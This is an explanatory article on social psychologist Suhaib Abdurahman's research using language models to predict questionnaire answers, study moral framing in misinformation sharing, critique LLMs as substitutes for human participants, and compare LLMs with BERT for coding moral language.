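# Suhaib Abdurahman: career and research on language models, psychology and moral values

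## Education, career and early research on values and language

Suhaib Abdurahman is a social psychologist who first trained as a process engineer. He uses text to measure people's personalities and moral values. Since 2023, much of his work has been about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Psychologists quickly began using these models in place of research participants and as a cheap way to analyze text. Abdurahman is first author of a 2024 critique of such uses in the journal *PNAS Nexus* and of a 2025 guide to evaluating LLMs in social science. He had already been using older, smaller language models as measuring instruments for several years before these publications.

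### Education and posts

Abdurahman's CV of October 2025 lists three completed degrees, all from Berlin: a bachelor's (2018) and a master's (2021) in energy and process engineering from the Technical University, and a bachelor's in psychology (2021) from the Free University. His university profile, USC Dornsife's *Suhaib Abdurahman*, also lists the University of Melbourne, with no date or degree. Between 2018 and 2021 he held research roles at both Berlin universities and at the University of Pennsylvania. For part of that time he also worked at MicroEnergy International, where he automated financial reports.

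Since 2021 he has worked in the Morality & Language Lab at the University of Southern California (USC) under Morteza Dehghani, his doctoral adviser. He spent part of 2024 as a visiting fellow with Nour Kteily at the Kellogg School of Management, building a system of LLM agents for simulating social dynamics. In the summer of 2025 he was an intern on Amazon's Bedrock Agents team, working on coordination between AI agents. His CV lists 2026 as the expected year of his PhD. In June 2026 he described himself as a researcher and applied scientist, listed the USC doctorate without a completion date and named no employer.

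Abdurahman's clearest personal statement is on his USC profile, where he describes his interest as "grounding computational methods (especially natural language processing) in psychological theory". There appear to be no published interviews with him, so his views have to be gathered mainly from co-authored papers, and it is often impossible to tell who held a given opinion most strongly.

### Predicting answers to questions nobody asked

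Abdurahman began his first published project before he joined USC. A questionnaire directly measures only the answers to the questions it includes, so he and his colleagues tried to use the wording of questions to infer how people would answer ones they hadn't been asked. He worked with Huy Vu, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, and with the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia and the computer scientist Lyle Ungar, both at the University of Pennsylvania.

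The method depends on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Each list is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where "I adapt easily to new situations" lies near other sentences about flexibility and far from sentences about tidiness. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v, u·v / (|u||v|), which reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. The team took its embeddings from BERT, a language model that represents a word's meaning using the words on both sides of it. Researchers mostly use BERT to turn text into numbers, and it does not hold conversations.

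Vu, Abdurahman and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Responses to Psychological Questionnaires from Participants’ Social Media Posts*, studied 1,000 Facebook users who had each written at least 300 posts and answered 100 questions about the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The team reduced each question to 55 numbers and each person's posts to 250. They then hid some of the answers and tried to predict them in three situations.

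When the person was familiar and the question new, the model learned from 90 of that person's answers and predicted the other ten. Its predictions correlated with the real answers at .32, compared with .11 for a baseline that guessed the person's average. When the question was familiar and the person new, the correlation was .42, but guessing the average answer to each question gave .39, so the Facebook posts added little. When both were new, the correlation fell to .22, and the baseline had no predictive value.

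The result for new questions is more interesting, but also modest. The average error on the five-point answer scale was 1.03 points, compared with 1.05 for the baseline. Fang (2022), in *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, described the gain from question embeddings as moderate, which seems fair.

Abdurahman, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Personality Assessment*, dropped the Facebook posts and concentrated on the questions. Wanling Zou of Pennsylvania joined the team. According to the paper's statement of roles, Abdurahman led the formal analysis and the writing and shared the design of the method equally with others. They replaced plain BERT with Sentence-BERT, a version whose training pushes sentences with similar meanings towards similar embeddings. The procedure that worked best is simple enough to do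 by hand, given the embeddings:

1. Turn every question into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. For a question the person has not answered, find the five answered questions whose embeddings lie closest to it.
3. Average the person's answers to those five. If they are 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4, the prediction is 4.

The model knew nothing about which trait a question was meant to measure, or whether agreeing with it counted for or against that trait. In the main test, on 2,749 people who had taken a 100-question Big Five test through a Facebook application, predictions correlated with real answers at .45 on average. Squared, that is roughly a fifth of the variation in a typical person's answers. Two older ways of turning text into numbers did far worse on the same task: averaging the embeddings of single words gave .13, and counting words from psychological word lists gave .10. (The .45 should not be set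 directly against the .32 of 2020, because the earlier paper pooled all the answers into one correlation and the later one averaged a separate correlation for each person.)

To find out whether .45 was a good result, the team paid people to do the same task. Each judge saw 90 of a stranger's answers and predicted the remaining ten, and the most accurate tenth of judges received a bonus. In one experiment, 600 judges made predictions about three strangers, and the model averaged .48 while the judges averaged .47. In a second, another 600 judges covered 60 strangers, chosen to range from the model's worst cases to its best. The team repeated the second experiment with three more questionnaires and tested the model, without judges, on a very large pool of personality questions.

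| Questionnaire | People | Questions | Model's average correlation | Model and judges, on 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | 2,749 | 100 | .45 | .47 and .49 |
| 16 Personality Factors | 49,159 | 163 | .39 | .40 and .39 |
| RIASEC (work interests) | 135,764 | 48 | .35 | .38 and .32 |
| Humor Styles | 590 | 32 | .34 | .42 and .42 |
| International Personality Item Pool | 161 | over 3,500 | .37 | no judges |

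No difference between the model and the judges was statistically significant. People who were hard for the judges to predict also tended to be hard for the model (the two sets of scores correlated at .76 for the Big Five), so some of the error probably comes from the people and the questions. The model did worse than the judges on one set of ten questions for a person who had given contradictory answers about conscientiousness. Averaging produced middling values that correlated with the real answers at −.26, while the judges' predictions correlated at .57, perhaps because the judges ignored part of the contradiction.

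The last set of tests used only the wording of the questions, not the answers. A classifier put questions from the large pool into the right one of 242 categories 25% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing. Many of its mistakes were near misses, such as filing a question about forgiving others under forgiveness when the official category was compassion.

Researchers can use this method to estimate how people would answer questions that a long questionnaire left out, but they still need participants. In the main tests, the model had nine tenths of each person's answers before it predicted anything, which is a much easier task than having an LLM produce the answers of people who were never surveyed.

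### Moral foundations and the sharing of false news

At USC, Abdurahman's subject shifted from personality to morality. His adviser, Dehghani, is a professor of psychology and computer science who has a doctorate in computer science and did postdoctoral work in psychology. The publications on USC Dornsife's *Morteza Dehghani* page show that his group starts from a psychological theory of moral concerns, labels examples of each concern in real text, and trains a program to find the same concerns in more text than anyone could read. The group's work includes the 2019 Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which contains about 35,000 tweets that people labelled for moral sentiment. Researchers can also skip the theory and let an algorithm pick out whatever words predict a behaviour. This can work well for prediction, but psychologists then have to guess what the words have in common.

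The corpus is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that morality consists of several separate concerns. The version relevant here has six: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they earn), loyalty, authority and purity. The second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2, 2023) measures how strongly a person endorses each, using 36 statements such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue". Researchers often group care and equality as "individualizing" values, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity as "binding" values, which hold groups together. This grouping may be specific to Western cultures. American liberals tend to put individualizing values first, while conservatives weigh the two sets of values more evenly.

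In *Targeting Audiences’ Moral Values Shapes Misinformation Sharing* (2024), Abdurahman, Nils Reimer and colleagues used this scheme to study why people share false news. They hypothesized that people share a post more readily when its moral language matches their own values, whatever the underlying news. Abdurahman led the design, analysis and writing. Reimer, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, contributed equally to much of this work, and Dehghani supervised.

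To test it, they needed posts that differed in moral language but were otherwise as similar as possible. They took 51 true and false headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes and wrote three comments on each, one appealing to individualizing values, one to binding values and one to neither. For a true headline about Twitter adding a dislike button, one comment complained that people would use it to harass women and minorities, another that people would use it to smear patriots, and the third complained about needless buttons. In a pilot, 615 American Twitter users rated how well such posts fitted their values. The team used those ratings to select 20 headlines, ten true and ten false, with three comments each.

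A new sample of 505 people then each saw six posts and rated how likely they would be to share each one publicly, like it, send it privately or mention it offline. The average of these ratings measured their intention to share. Binding values one standard deviation higher were associated with an intention to share that was .26 standard deviations higher when the comment used binding language, and .14 higher when it used individualizing language. The difference of .12 (95% interval .03 to .21) is the effect of matching the language to the person's values. For individualizing values, the effect was .16 (.09 to .24). A replication with 533 people found effects of .14 for binding values and .15 for individualizing values.

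These effects were small, but they appeared in both experiments and held after controlling for how interesting or believable people found the headline. Moral values and framing together also predicted sharing better than political orientation did, but they were far from the main influence. In the first experiment, the model with values and framing explained about 8% of the variation in sharing intentions, while a model based on ratings of the post, especially how interesting it seemed, explained 21%.

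The evidence that matching matters more for false news is weaker. Across the two experiments, the gap was .12 to .16 for false headlines and .06 to .13 for true ones, and the uncertainty ranges for three of the four true-headline estimates included zero. However, the ranges for false and true headlines overlap heavily, and the comparison was not in the preregistered plan. The experiments also used only ten headlines of each kind. The list in *Supplemental Material for Targeting Audiences’ Moral Values Shapes Misinformation Sharing* includes false headlines about refugees with tuberculosis and the racial wealth gap, and true ones about an invisible sculpture and the origin of the name Bluetooth. Some of the apparent difference may therefore come from comparing heated topics with trivial ones.

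The 533-person experiment also tested a popular explanation that false news spreads because people do not stop to think. Matching posts did not make participants deliberate less, as they should have if moral language worked by distraction. This held both for participants' own reports of how much they had deliberated and for the time they took to decide. People who scored well on a test of analytical thinking were no less susceptible to matching. Abdurahman and colleagues suggest that moral conviction motivates sharing and can outweigh a concern for accuracy. They acknowledge that they measured deliberation but did not manipulate it, so they could not rule out a role for it.

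In later experiments, reported in *Moral Deliberation Reduces People’s Intentions to Share Headlines* (2026), participants listed reasons why sharing a headline would be ethical or unethical. This lowered their intention to share fake news, even when it was labeled as false. Prompts to deliberate about something other than morality were less effective. The two results are consistent if what people think about matters more than how much they think.

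What participants said they would share in a survey may not match what they share online. They saw the posts one after another, without friends' messages or advertisements in between, and saying they would share a post had no consequences for them. The team therefore also analysed 809,414 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and mandates, sent by 20,235 users between June and November 2021. They trained a BERT classifier on the Twitter corpus to detect moral language. Its F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure that combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, was .84 for telling moral from neutral tweets and .76 for telling binding from individualizing ones. They estimated each user's politics from the political accounts the user followed.

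Tweets in individualizing language drew about 1.5 times as many retweets and 2.5 times as many likes when they came from liberals as when they came from conservatives. For binding language, the advantage of conservative senders was smaller and not statistically reliable. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments. Twitter supplied no data on who had read a tweet, so the sender's politics stood in for the audience's values, and a liberal's tweet may differ from a conservative's in its argument as well as its moral vocabulary. The collection also contained some true information, so a further check used 54,885 tweets that linked to low-credibility websites. In these tweets, both kinds of matching between the sender's politics and the moral language were associated with more retweets, by factors of 1.3 and 1.4, but liberals no longer gained from choosing individualizing over binding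 language.

The paper appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. Abdurahman's CV dates it 2024, but press coverage came the following summer. Babu (2025) reported on it for the Indian outlet NewsX on 16 June in *New Study Reveals Moral Values Drive Fake News Sharing On Social Media*. NDTV's *You Might Be Spreading Fake News Online Without Even Realising It* paraphrased the findings without quoting any of the researchers, and Psychology Today also covered the study.

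### A first comparison with generative models

All of this work used language models to turn text into numbers or labels. Abdurahman's first documented work on models that generate text was a 2023 talk with Vu, "Investigating Social Inferences in Large Language Models", at a conference on the psychology of technology. In a side project on the same subject, he compared how well small models such as BERT, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could draw conclusions about people from psychological questionnaires. The generative models were more accurate but also more biased, and it was harder to see how they had reached their answers. His summary gives no sample sizes or scores, and his list of publications includes no paper from the project, so the size of either difference is unknown.

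## Can language models stand in for human participants?

While Abdurahman was comparing how well different models could draw conclusions about people, other psychologists were asking whether models could replace people in research. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short moral scenarios from earlier studies, such as stealing a parking space or saving someone from a car. Its ratings correlated with the average human ratings at .95. This surprised the team, who had doubted LLMs could capture human judgments.

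In their article, they called the result "just one anecdote" and thought moral scenarios might be unusually easy for LLMs, because people's judgments depend heavily on obvious features such as intention and harm. GPT-3.5 missed some conflicts between values. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. They expected LLMs to be most accurate about Western English speakers. They wrote that any one LLM can act as only a single participant, because it tends to collapse many people's opinions into one. They concluded that "human participants are safe for now" and recommended using LLMs to try out ideas, pilot questions and check results after collecting human data.

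### The case against replacing participants

Abdurahman, Mohammad Atari and seven colleagues replied to this proposal and the wider enthusiasm around it in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in July 2024. The argument is not Abdurahman's alone, since he and Atari, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, contributed equally and Atari was the corresponding author. Medical Xpress' *Should AI be used in psychological research?* (2024) credited the work to "Mohammad Atari and colleagues".

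The team argues against what they call "GPTology", the hurried and unjustified use of LLMs either as replacements for participants or as an all-purpose tool for analyzing text. They found that ChatGPT coded moral language poorly without examples, and that small changes to a prompt altered its answers. They compared GPTology to the early days of brain imaging, when some researchers used the new scanners carelessly. Another team illustrated that problem by finding apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

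The argument about participants begins with training data. Models such as GPT learn mostly from English text by people in WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), which already supply most of psychology's participants. Earlier work by Atari and others had found that the less WEIRD a population is, the less GPT's answers resemble those of its members. Critics had coined the term WEIRD to push psychologists to study a wider range of people, so replacing participants with LLMs would be a step backward. Dillion and colleagues had already granted much of this, citing the Hadza of Tanzania as people whose judgments LLMs could not model.

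LLMs also tend to repeat one answer to questions about values, where there is no correct answer and people disagree. To measure this, Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the MFQ-2, a questionnaire on six moral foundations, 1,000 times. They chose it because it was new in 2023 and its statements were unlikely to be in the model's training text. They compared the model's answers with those of 3,902 people from 19 populations. Even with settings that allowed the most variety, the variance of GPT-3.5's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than the human variance, depending on the foundation (about 7 to 11 times smaller in standard deviations).

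Differences between the 19 populations caused some of the spread in human answers, but the model's answers also varied less than those of people within a single group. On a Big Five questionnaire that 3,924 people had answered, ChatGPT's answers varied less on every trait than those of liberals, moderates or conservatives. Its average answers were more agreeable than those of all three groups, by 0.23 standard deviations compared with liberals and 0.40 compared with conservatives. On a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, it scored 0.44 standard deviations below men but 0.23 above explicitly liberal people.

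The remaining objection is that the correlations among the six foundations looked substantially different in GPT-3.5's 1,000 sets of answers than in the human data. Psychologists check a questionnaire partly by looking at whether its scores correlate with one another as theory predicts, a pattern they call a nomological network. But the difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because correlations across repeated runs of one model describe how its random choices vary together, and there is no particular reason for them to resemble differences between people.

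### Why repeated answers are not a sample of people

An LLM produces text by giving each possible next word a score, called a logit, and turning the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of option i, its probability is:

P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

The denominator sums over all the options, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the "temperature", a setting that researchers can change. When T is close to zero, the model almost always produces the option with the highest score. At higher temperatures, it is more likely to produce one of the others.

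Suppose the answers 5, 4 and 3 on a five-point scale have scores of 5, 2 and 0, and the other answers are too unlikely to matter. At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. If a researcher asks the question many times, the answers will have a variance of about 0.07. People spread evenly over the answers 1 to 5 would have a variance of 2, nearly 30 times as much.

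The small variance in this example reflects how certain one model is about its answer, not how much people differ. Abdurahman and colleagues compare the procedure to asking the same participant repeatedly. Raising the temperature to T = 2 changes the probabilities to about 77%, 17% and 6% and increases the variance to 0.33, but only because every answer is now more random, and still no simulated person consistently holds the minority view.

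This also explains how the .95 correlation that Dillion and colleagues found is compatible with a variance 43 to 121 times too small. They correlated GPT-3.5's ratings with average human ratings across scenarios. A respondent who gave each scenario's average human rating would get a correlation of 1, but those ratings would not show how much people disagree.

The MFQ-2 result is therefore strong evidence against one low-effort method that some researchers were using at the time. It is much weaker evidence about asking an LLM to answer as 3,902 different people. On that question, the paper relied mostly on other studies, which had found that such prompts brought answers closer to human ones but left gaps and sometimes produced stereotypes.

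Other critics reached similar conclusions. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) also replied to Dillion and colleagues, arguing in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are indispensable. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists "treating LLMs as the average human" as a fallacy, but supports using LLMs for simulation when researchers check the output against human data. Abdurahman and colleagues also thought LLMs could supplement research on people and might become useful simulators, and they expected newer models to fix some of the problems. Abdurahman later pursued the idea of simulation with groups of AI agents.

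### Personas and newer models

The GPT-3.5 figures are out of date. By late 2026, researchers were testing models several generations newer, usually by describing a particular person for the model to imitate. This is the standard form of silicon sampling, the use of LLM answers in place of human participants' answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) traces the term to Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 demographic backstories and reproduced the distribution of opinions in an American election survey. They did not test whether GPT-3 could predict individuals' answers.

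Personas do produce more variety, but it is often the wrong kind. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, told three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents, and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. One of their surveys covered climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. On that survey, the simulated public differed from the human one as follows, with the human value set to 1:

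| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on different issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The spread within parties was 1.1 to 2.4 times too narrow, compared with 7 to 11 times for GPT-3.5. The surveys and methods differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that personas remove much of the problem that the 2024 paper measured. The remaining problem is closer to caricature, because the simulated Democrats and Republicans mostly followed the party line, while real people hold mixtures of opinions that their party doesn't predict. GPT-6.1 Sol did worst, but it answered all the questions at once while the other two models answered them separately,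 which may partly explain the result.

Bang and colleagues also tested the usual remedies, including higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and longer backstories. These weakened the excessive correlations by making each simulated person less consistent. With Qwen, the test-retest reliability of the answers was only 33% to 59% of that of real people asked again ten days later. The 2024 argument about temperature also applies to these personas. The team got better results by giving each simulated person lasting traits: a level of political engagement, priorities among six values, and particular issues on which the person departed from their party. At a matched level of consistency, this method reproduced human correlations better than any alternative on the two open models. The errors were still larger than those between two human samples, and the gains on GPT-6.1 Sol were partial.

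*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a direct follow-up, gave the MFQ-2 to two small models with prompts for different cultures. Llama 3.1 8B's answers differed little between cultures on authority and loyalty, where people differ most. Mistral 7B's answers varied more, but they differed from people's in the same way whatever culture the prompt named. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) also tested small models, and found that personas gave no consistent overall benefit in matching American answers to the World Values Survey.

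A newer model does not necessarily help. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 LLMs the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer a 68-question work survey. The LLMs got the direction of many relationships right. However, a simulated employee's answers varied less from question to question than a real employee's (a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19), and a simple classifier could tell simulated from real respondents almost perfectly. The LLM answers also showed statistically significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, on four of seven paths where the human data showed none.

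In *Probable but Not Valid* (October 2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė extended the comparison to 47 LLMs, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 for overall resemblance to the human one. The newest version did reliably worse than an earlier one in five of ten product lines, and reliably better in none. The best LLM scored .813. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that imitates the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers, scored .824 when fitted only to other respondents. The score is a fairly rough measure, since a second sample of 100 real people scored below the best LLMs. They also ran the LLMs with minimal reasoning, so other settings might give different results.

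The profiles are part of the difficulty. A statistical model that used the same facts about each employee, such as age, education and job, predicted that person's answers only 1.0% better than the answer frequencies of other respondents did. If these facts are such weak predictors, a better language model cannot make much better predictions from them.

### Models that learn from human answers

The results most favorable to simulation come from studies that gave models much richer information about people. In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues built an agent for each of 1,052 Americans from a qualitative interview about that person's life. Each interview lasted two hours, according to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*. The agents reproduced people's answers to a large social survey 85% as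 accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is not 85% raw agreement. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, the agent would match 68%. Agents given only demographic facts scored about 70% on the same measure, so the interviews added roughly 15 points.

This is an advance on anything the 2024 paper tested, and it weakens any general claim that LLMs cannot represent differences between individuals. Participants are still needed, though, because somebody has to interview each person first. Abdurahman's earlier personality work had the same limit, since his model could predict answers to new questions well only when it had most of a person's other answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe a similar result from other researchers, whose LLM, trained on waves of the General Social Survey, predicted missing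 answers well but did worse on questions that no one had been asked.

Another approach is to train a language model on human behavior from many experiments, as Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did with Llama 3.1 in *Centaur*. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), their training data came from 160 psychological experiments, and the resulting model matched human behavior better than both the original Llama and existing cognitive models, including on some tasks outside its training data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human choices shows that the model works like a human mind, and argues for closely examining the training data before interpreting the model's performance. This dispute matters to psychologists who want to explain behavior rather than only predict it.

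LLMs are also useful when a researcher needs an average or the likely direction of an effect. In their October paper, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite work in which LLM simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. This supports the uses that Dillion and colleagues recommended, such as piloting a study before recruiting people. But in *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated an unpublished Korean experiment on buying instant noodles and found that models close to the human average could still get the distribution of purchases wrong.

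Later research supports the objection about WEIRD data, at least for models up to GPT-4o. Atari continued this research without Abdurahman in a 2026 paper led by Aliah Zewail, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*. It compares GPT models' estimates of the average person's moral values in 48 countries with survey answers from more than 90,000 people. The models tended to overestimate concern for care and underestimate concern for purity. UMass Amherst (2026) reported that GPT-4o was more accurate about Western nations, and that the models portrayed less WEIRD nations as less morally concerned than they are. The size of this bias in the newest models remains uncertain, because GPT-4o is now an old model and describing a country's average is a different task from answering as its citizens.

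### Homogenization

The 2024 paper also warned about homogenization, a loss of variety in psychology's samples and methods. If researchers everywhere question the same few models, they will learn about a narrower range of people, neglect other methods and be more likely to share the same errors. Abdurahman and colleagues called for more diverse human samples and a wider choice of methods. They used the MFQ-2 to measure a lack of variety in a model's answers, but did not measure whether psychology itself was already becoming more uniform.

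Zhivar Sourati, Dehghani and others at USC have studied a different loss of variety, in how people write and think. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) cite the 2024 paper as evidence that LLMs reflect WEIRD assumptions, and argue that people who rely on the same models may come to write and reason alike. *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published that review in March 2026, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published a larger study in August, with Sourati as first author. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the team analyzed more than 880,000 texts and had three LLMs rewrite thousands of them, which reduced variation in the complexity of the writing by 21% to 50% while mostly preserving the meaning. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* covers a related opinion piece on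 culture, led by Yalda Daryani with Sourati as a co-author. Abdurahman lists none of these three papers among his publications, although his adviser was involved in all of them.

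## Language models as tools for coding text, and rules for using them

Psychologists also use LLMs to code text, or sort posts, essays or interview answers into categories such as "angry" or "appeals to loyalty". In this role the model replaces research assistants rather than participants. The 2024 paper that argued against simulated participants also tested this use, and LLMs did much better at it, provided they had been trained for the task.

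### Why people disagree about moral language

The posts in the test came from a collection of 16,123 Reddit comments that Dehghani's group had built (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022, *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*). The group trained 27 undergraduates for two months to recognize the six moral foundations, then chose the five best as its main annotators. At least three people labeled each comment, and the majority decided which labels it received.

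Even after this training, the annotators often disagreed. People tend to imply moral values rather than state them, and a short comment gives little context. A comment such as "She reported her own brother to the police" could be a complaint about disloyalty or praise for respecting the law. The trainers wanted consistency, but they also accepted some disagreement and encouraged annotators not to abandon their own reading of a comment just to match the others.

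Moral labels are also rare. The majority found purity in only 323 comments, so a program that never used that label would be right 98% of the time and find nothing. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which Abdurahman's team had also used for its tweet classifier:

- Precision = correct detections / all detections
- Recall = correct detections / all real cases
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

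Suppose 10 of 100 comments appeal to purity, and a program flags 20 comments, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is .40, its recall is .80 and its F1 is .53. Its accuracy is 86%, lower than the 90% a program would get by flagging nothing. A comment counts as a "real case" if most of the human annotators said it was one, so F1 measures agreement with the annotators, even where they are wrong.

### ChatGPT with and without training

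Researchers can give a model a task in three ways. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only instructions, and in a few-shot test it also contains a few solved examples. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through extra training on labeled data. Abdurahman and colleagues tried all three with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on 2,983 posts. They compared it with BERT, the much smaller model from Abdurahman's earlier research, and with LIWC, a widely used dictionary program that counts words from validated lists.

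| Method | What it had to work with | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | Instructions | .22 |
| LIWC | Word lists | .27 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | Instructions and a few examples | .32 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Training on separate labeled posts | .48 |
| ChatGPT, fine-tuned | Training on the same posts as BERT | .53 |

Without training, ChatGPT did worse at coding posts than a method that counts words. Its odds of calling a post moral were about 13 times those of the human raters. Given a few examples, it overcorrected, and its odds of calling a post nonmoral were nearly twice theirs. But it did best once it was trained on labeled data, so the result is evidence against relying on convenient zero-shot coding rather than against using LLMs at all.

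The comparison also favors the trained models because fine-tuning teaches a model the habits of a particular group of annotators, such as how strong a hint of loyalty has to be before they label it. A short list of definitions can't convey all of those habits, so some of the gap between .22 and .53 may reflect them more than an understanding of morality. Fine-tuning also removes much of the convenience that attracted psychologists to ChatGPT, since someone must label the training posts first.

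The team also reported that ChatGPT's zero-shot labels agreed more with individualistic annotators than with collectivist or conservative ones. This finding deserves little weight because five main annotators are too few to separate the effects of politics, age, personality and moral values. Some of the estimates are also implausibly large, such as an increase of more than 31,000% in the odds of agreement for annotators who care more about harm.

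### The case for GPT

One target of the critique was a more optimistic study, which appeared in its final form a month later. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of GPT on about 48,000 texts in 12 languages, using simple prompts and no training. On news headlines, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of sentiment and emotions correlated with human ratings at .59 to .77, compared with .22 to .30 for dictionary methods. GPT-4 Turbo's average F1 for sentiment in eight African languages was .60, up from .46 for GPT-3.5. This is an advantage because psychologists have few other tools for some of these languages.

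Fine-tuned models were still usually better. Across 14 combinations of task and language, the best GPT version averaged .67 and the best competing model .74. On the Reddit moral labels, GPT-4 scored .53 for care but only .19 for purity and .17 for proportionality. Rathje and colleagues concluded that GPT may perform poorly on complex constructs and suggested fine-tuning for them. They cited a result from the 2024 critique as evidence that fine-tuning works.

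The two teams therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about which method should be the default. Rathje and colleagues stress that a model trained on one platform loses accuracy on another, while GPT needs no retraining. Abdurahman and colleagues reply that, on average, BERT outperformed GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo even on a platform it had not been trained on. The evidence supports starting with a simple prompt when coding sentiment or obvious emotions, and labeling some data first when coding moral foundations.

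### Newer models

A year later, Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, repeated the contest with newer models, including DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Averaged over five foundations (they merged equality and proportionality into fairness), the F1 scores were:

| Method | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the same platform | .58 | .74 |
| DeBERTa, trained on the other platform | .49 | .60 |
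| Claude Sonnet 4, zero-shot | .46 | .53 |
| o4-mini, zero-shot | .33 | .43 |

DeBERTa loses most of its lead over Claude when it is applied to a different platform, which supports part of Rathje's argument. Its scores may also overstate its performance. At any single cutoff, recall and miss rate must add up to 1, but DeBERTa's published figures do not, so the researchers apparently used different cutoffs for different measures.

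A month later, Skorski and Landowska (2025) concluded almost the opposite in *Beyond Human Judgment*, that LLMs typically rank among the best 25% of human annotators. They mainly changed how they defined a correct answer. In the first paper, a comment counted as moral if any annotator had said so. In the second, they used a statistical model to estimate how reliable each annotator was and what the true label probably was. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 70% of sanctity (another name for purity) on Reddit under the first definition and 8% under the second. Human annotators missed about half of all moral content under the second definition.

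This is good evidence that some of the LLMs' apparent errors are the annotators' errors. The LLMs' labels still need checking, because the second paper scored them on balanced accuracy, which gives little weight to false alarms when a label is rare. Claude wrongly flagged 9.5% of the Reddit comments that did not concern sanctity. If 2% of comments do concern it, as the human majority found, only about one in six of Claude's flags would be correct. The paper also did not compare the LLMs with a fine-tuned model.

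Fine-tuning an LLM does not guarantee that it will outperform BERT either. In a later version of their paper, Trager and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and its average F1 across the six foundations was about .40, compared with .49 for BERT. They trained only a small part of Llama but all of BERT, which may explain some of the difference.

A model that labels text poorly may still have the relevant concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), co-authored by Abdurahman and Dehghani, examined the internal representations of 14 open models and found that they distinguish the moral foundations in ways that align with human judgments. This structure was present before the models were trained to be assistants. A model may therefore represent loyalty fairly well but apply a different threshold from the annotators when prompted for a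 yes-or-no answer.

### Matching texts to questionnaires

Psychologists can also score a text by comparing it with the items of a validated questionnaire, instead of asking a model to judge it. Atari, Dehghani and a colleague introduced this method, called Contextualized Construct Representation (CCR), in 2023. It uses embeddings from a small model such as Sentence-BERT, as Abdurahman's personality research did, to measure how close the text is to each item, and then averages the results. An essay about sexual restraint would be close to the item "I believe chastity is an important virtue" and get a high purity score.

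Abdurahman and colleagues used CCR and zero-shot ChatGPT to infer people's values, politics and thinking style from their essays, then checked the results against the writers' own questionnaire answers. CCR did far better when ChatGPT estimated a whole trait at once (a difference of 2.25 standard deviations, 95% interval 0.62 to 3.88). When ChatGPT instead predicted the answer to each item and the team combined the predictions, the two methods performed about equally on essays about everyday life, but a large difference in either direction remains possible (interval −1.42 to 1.84).

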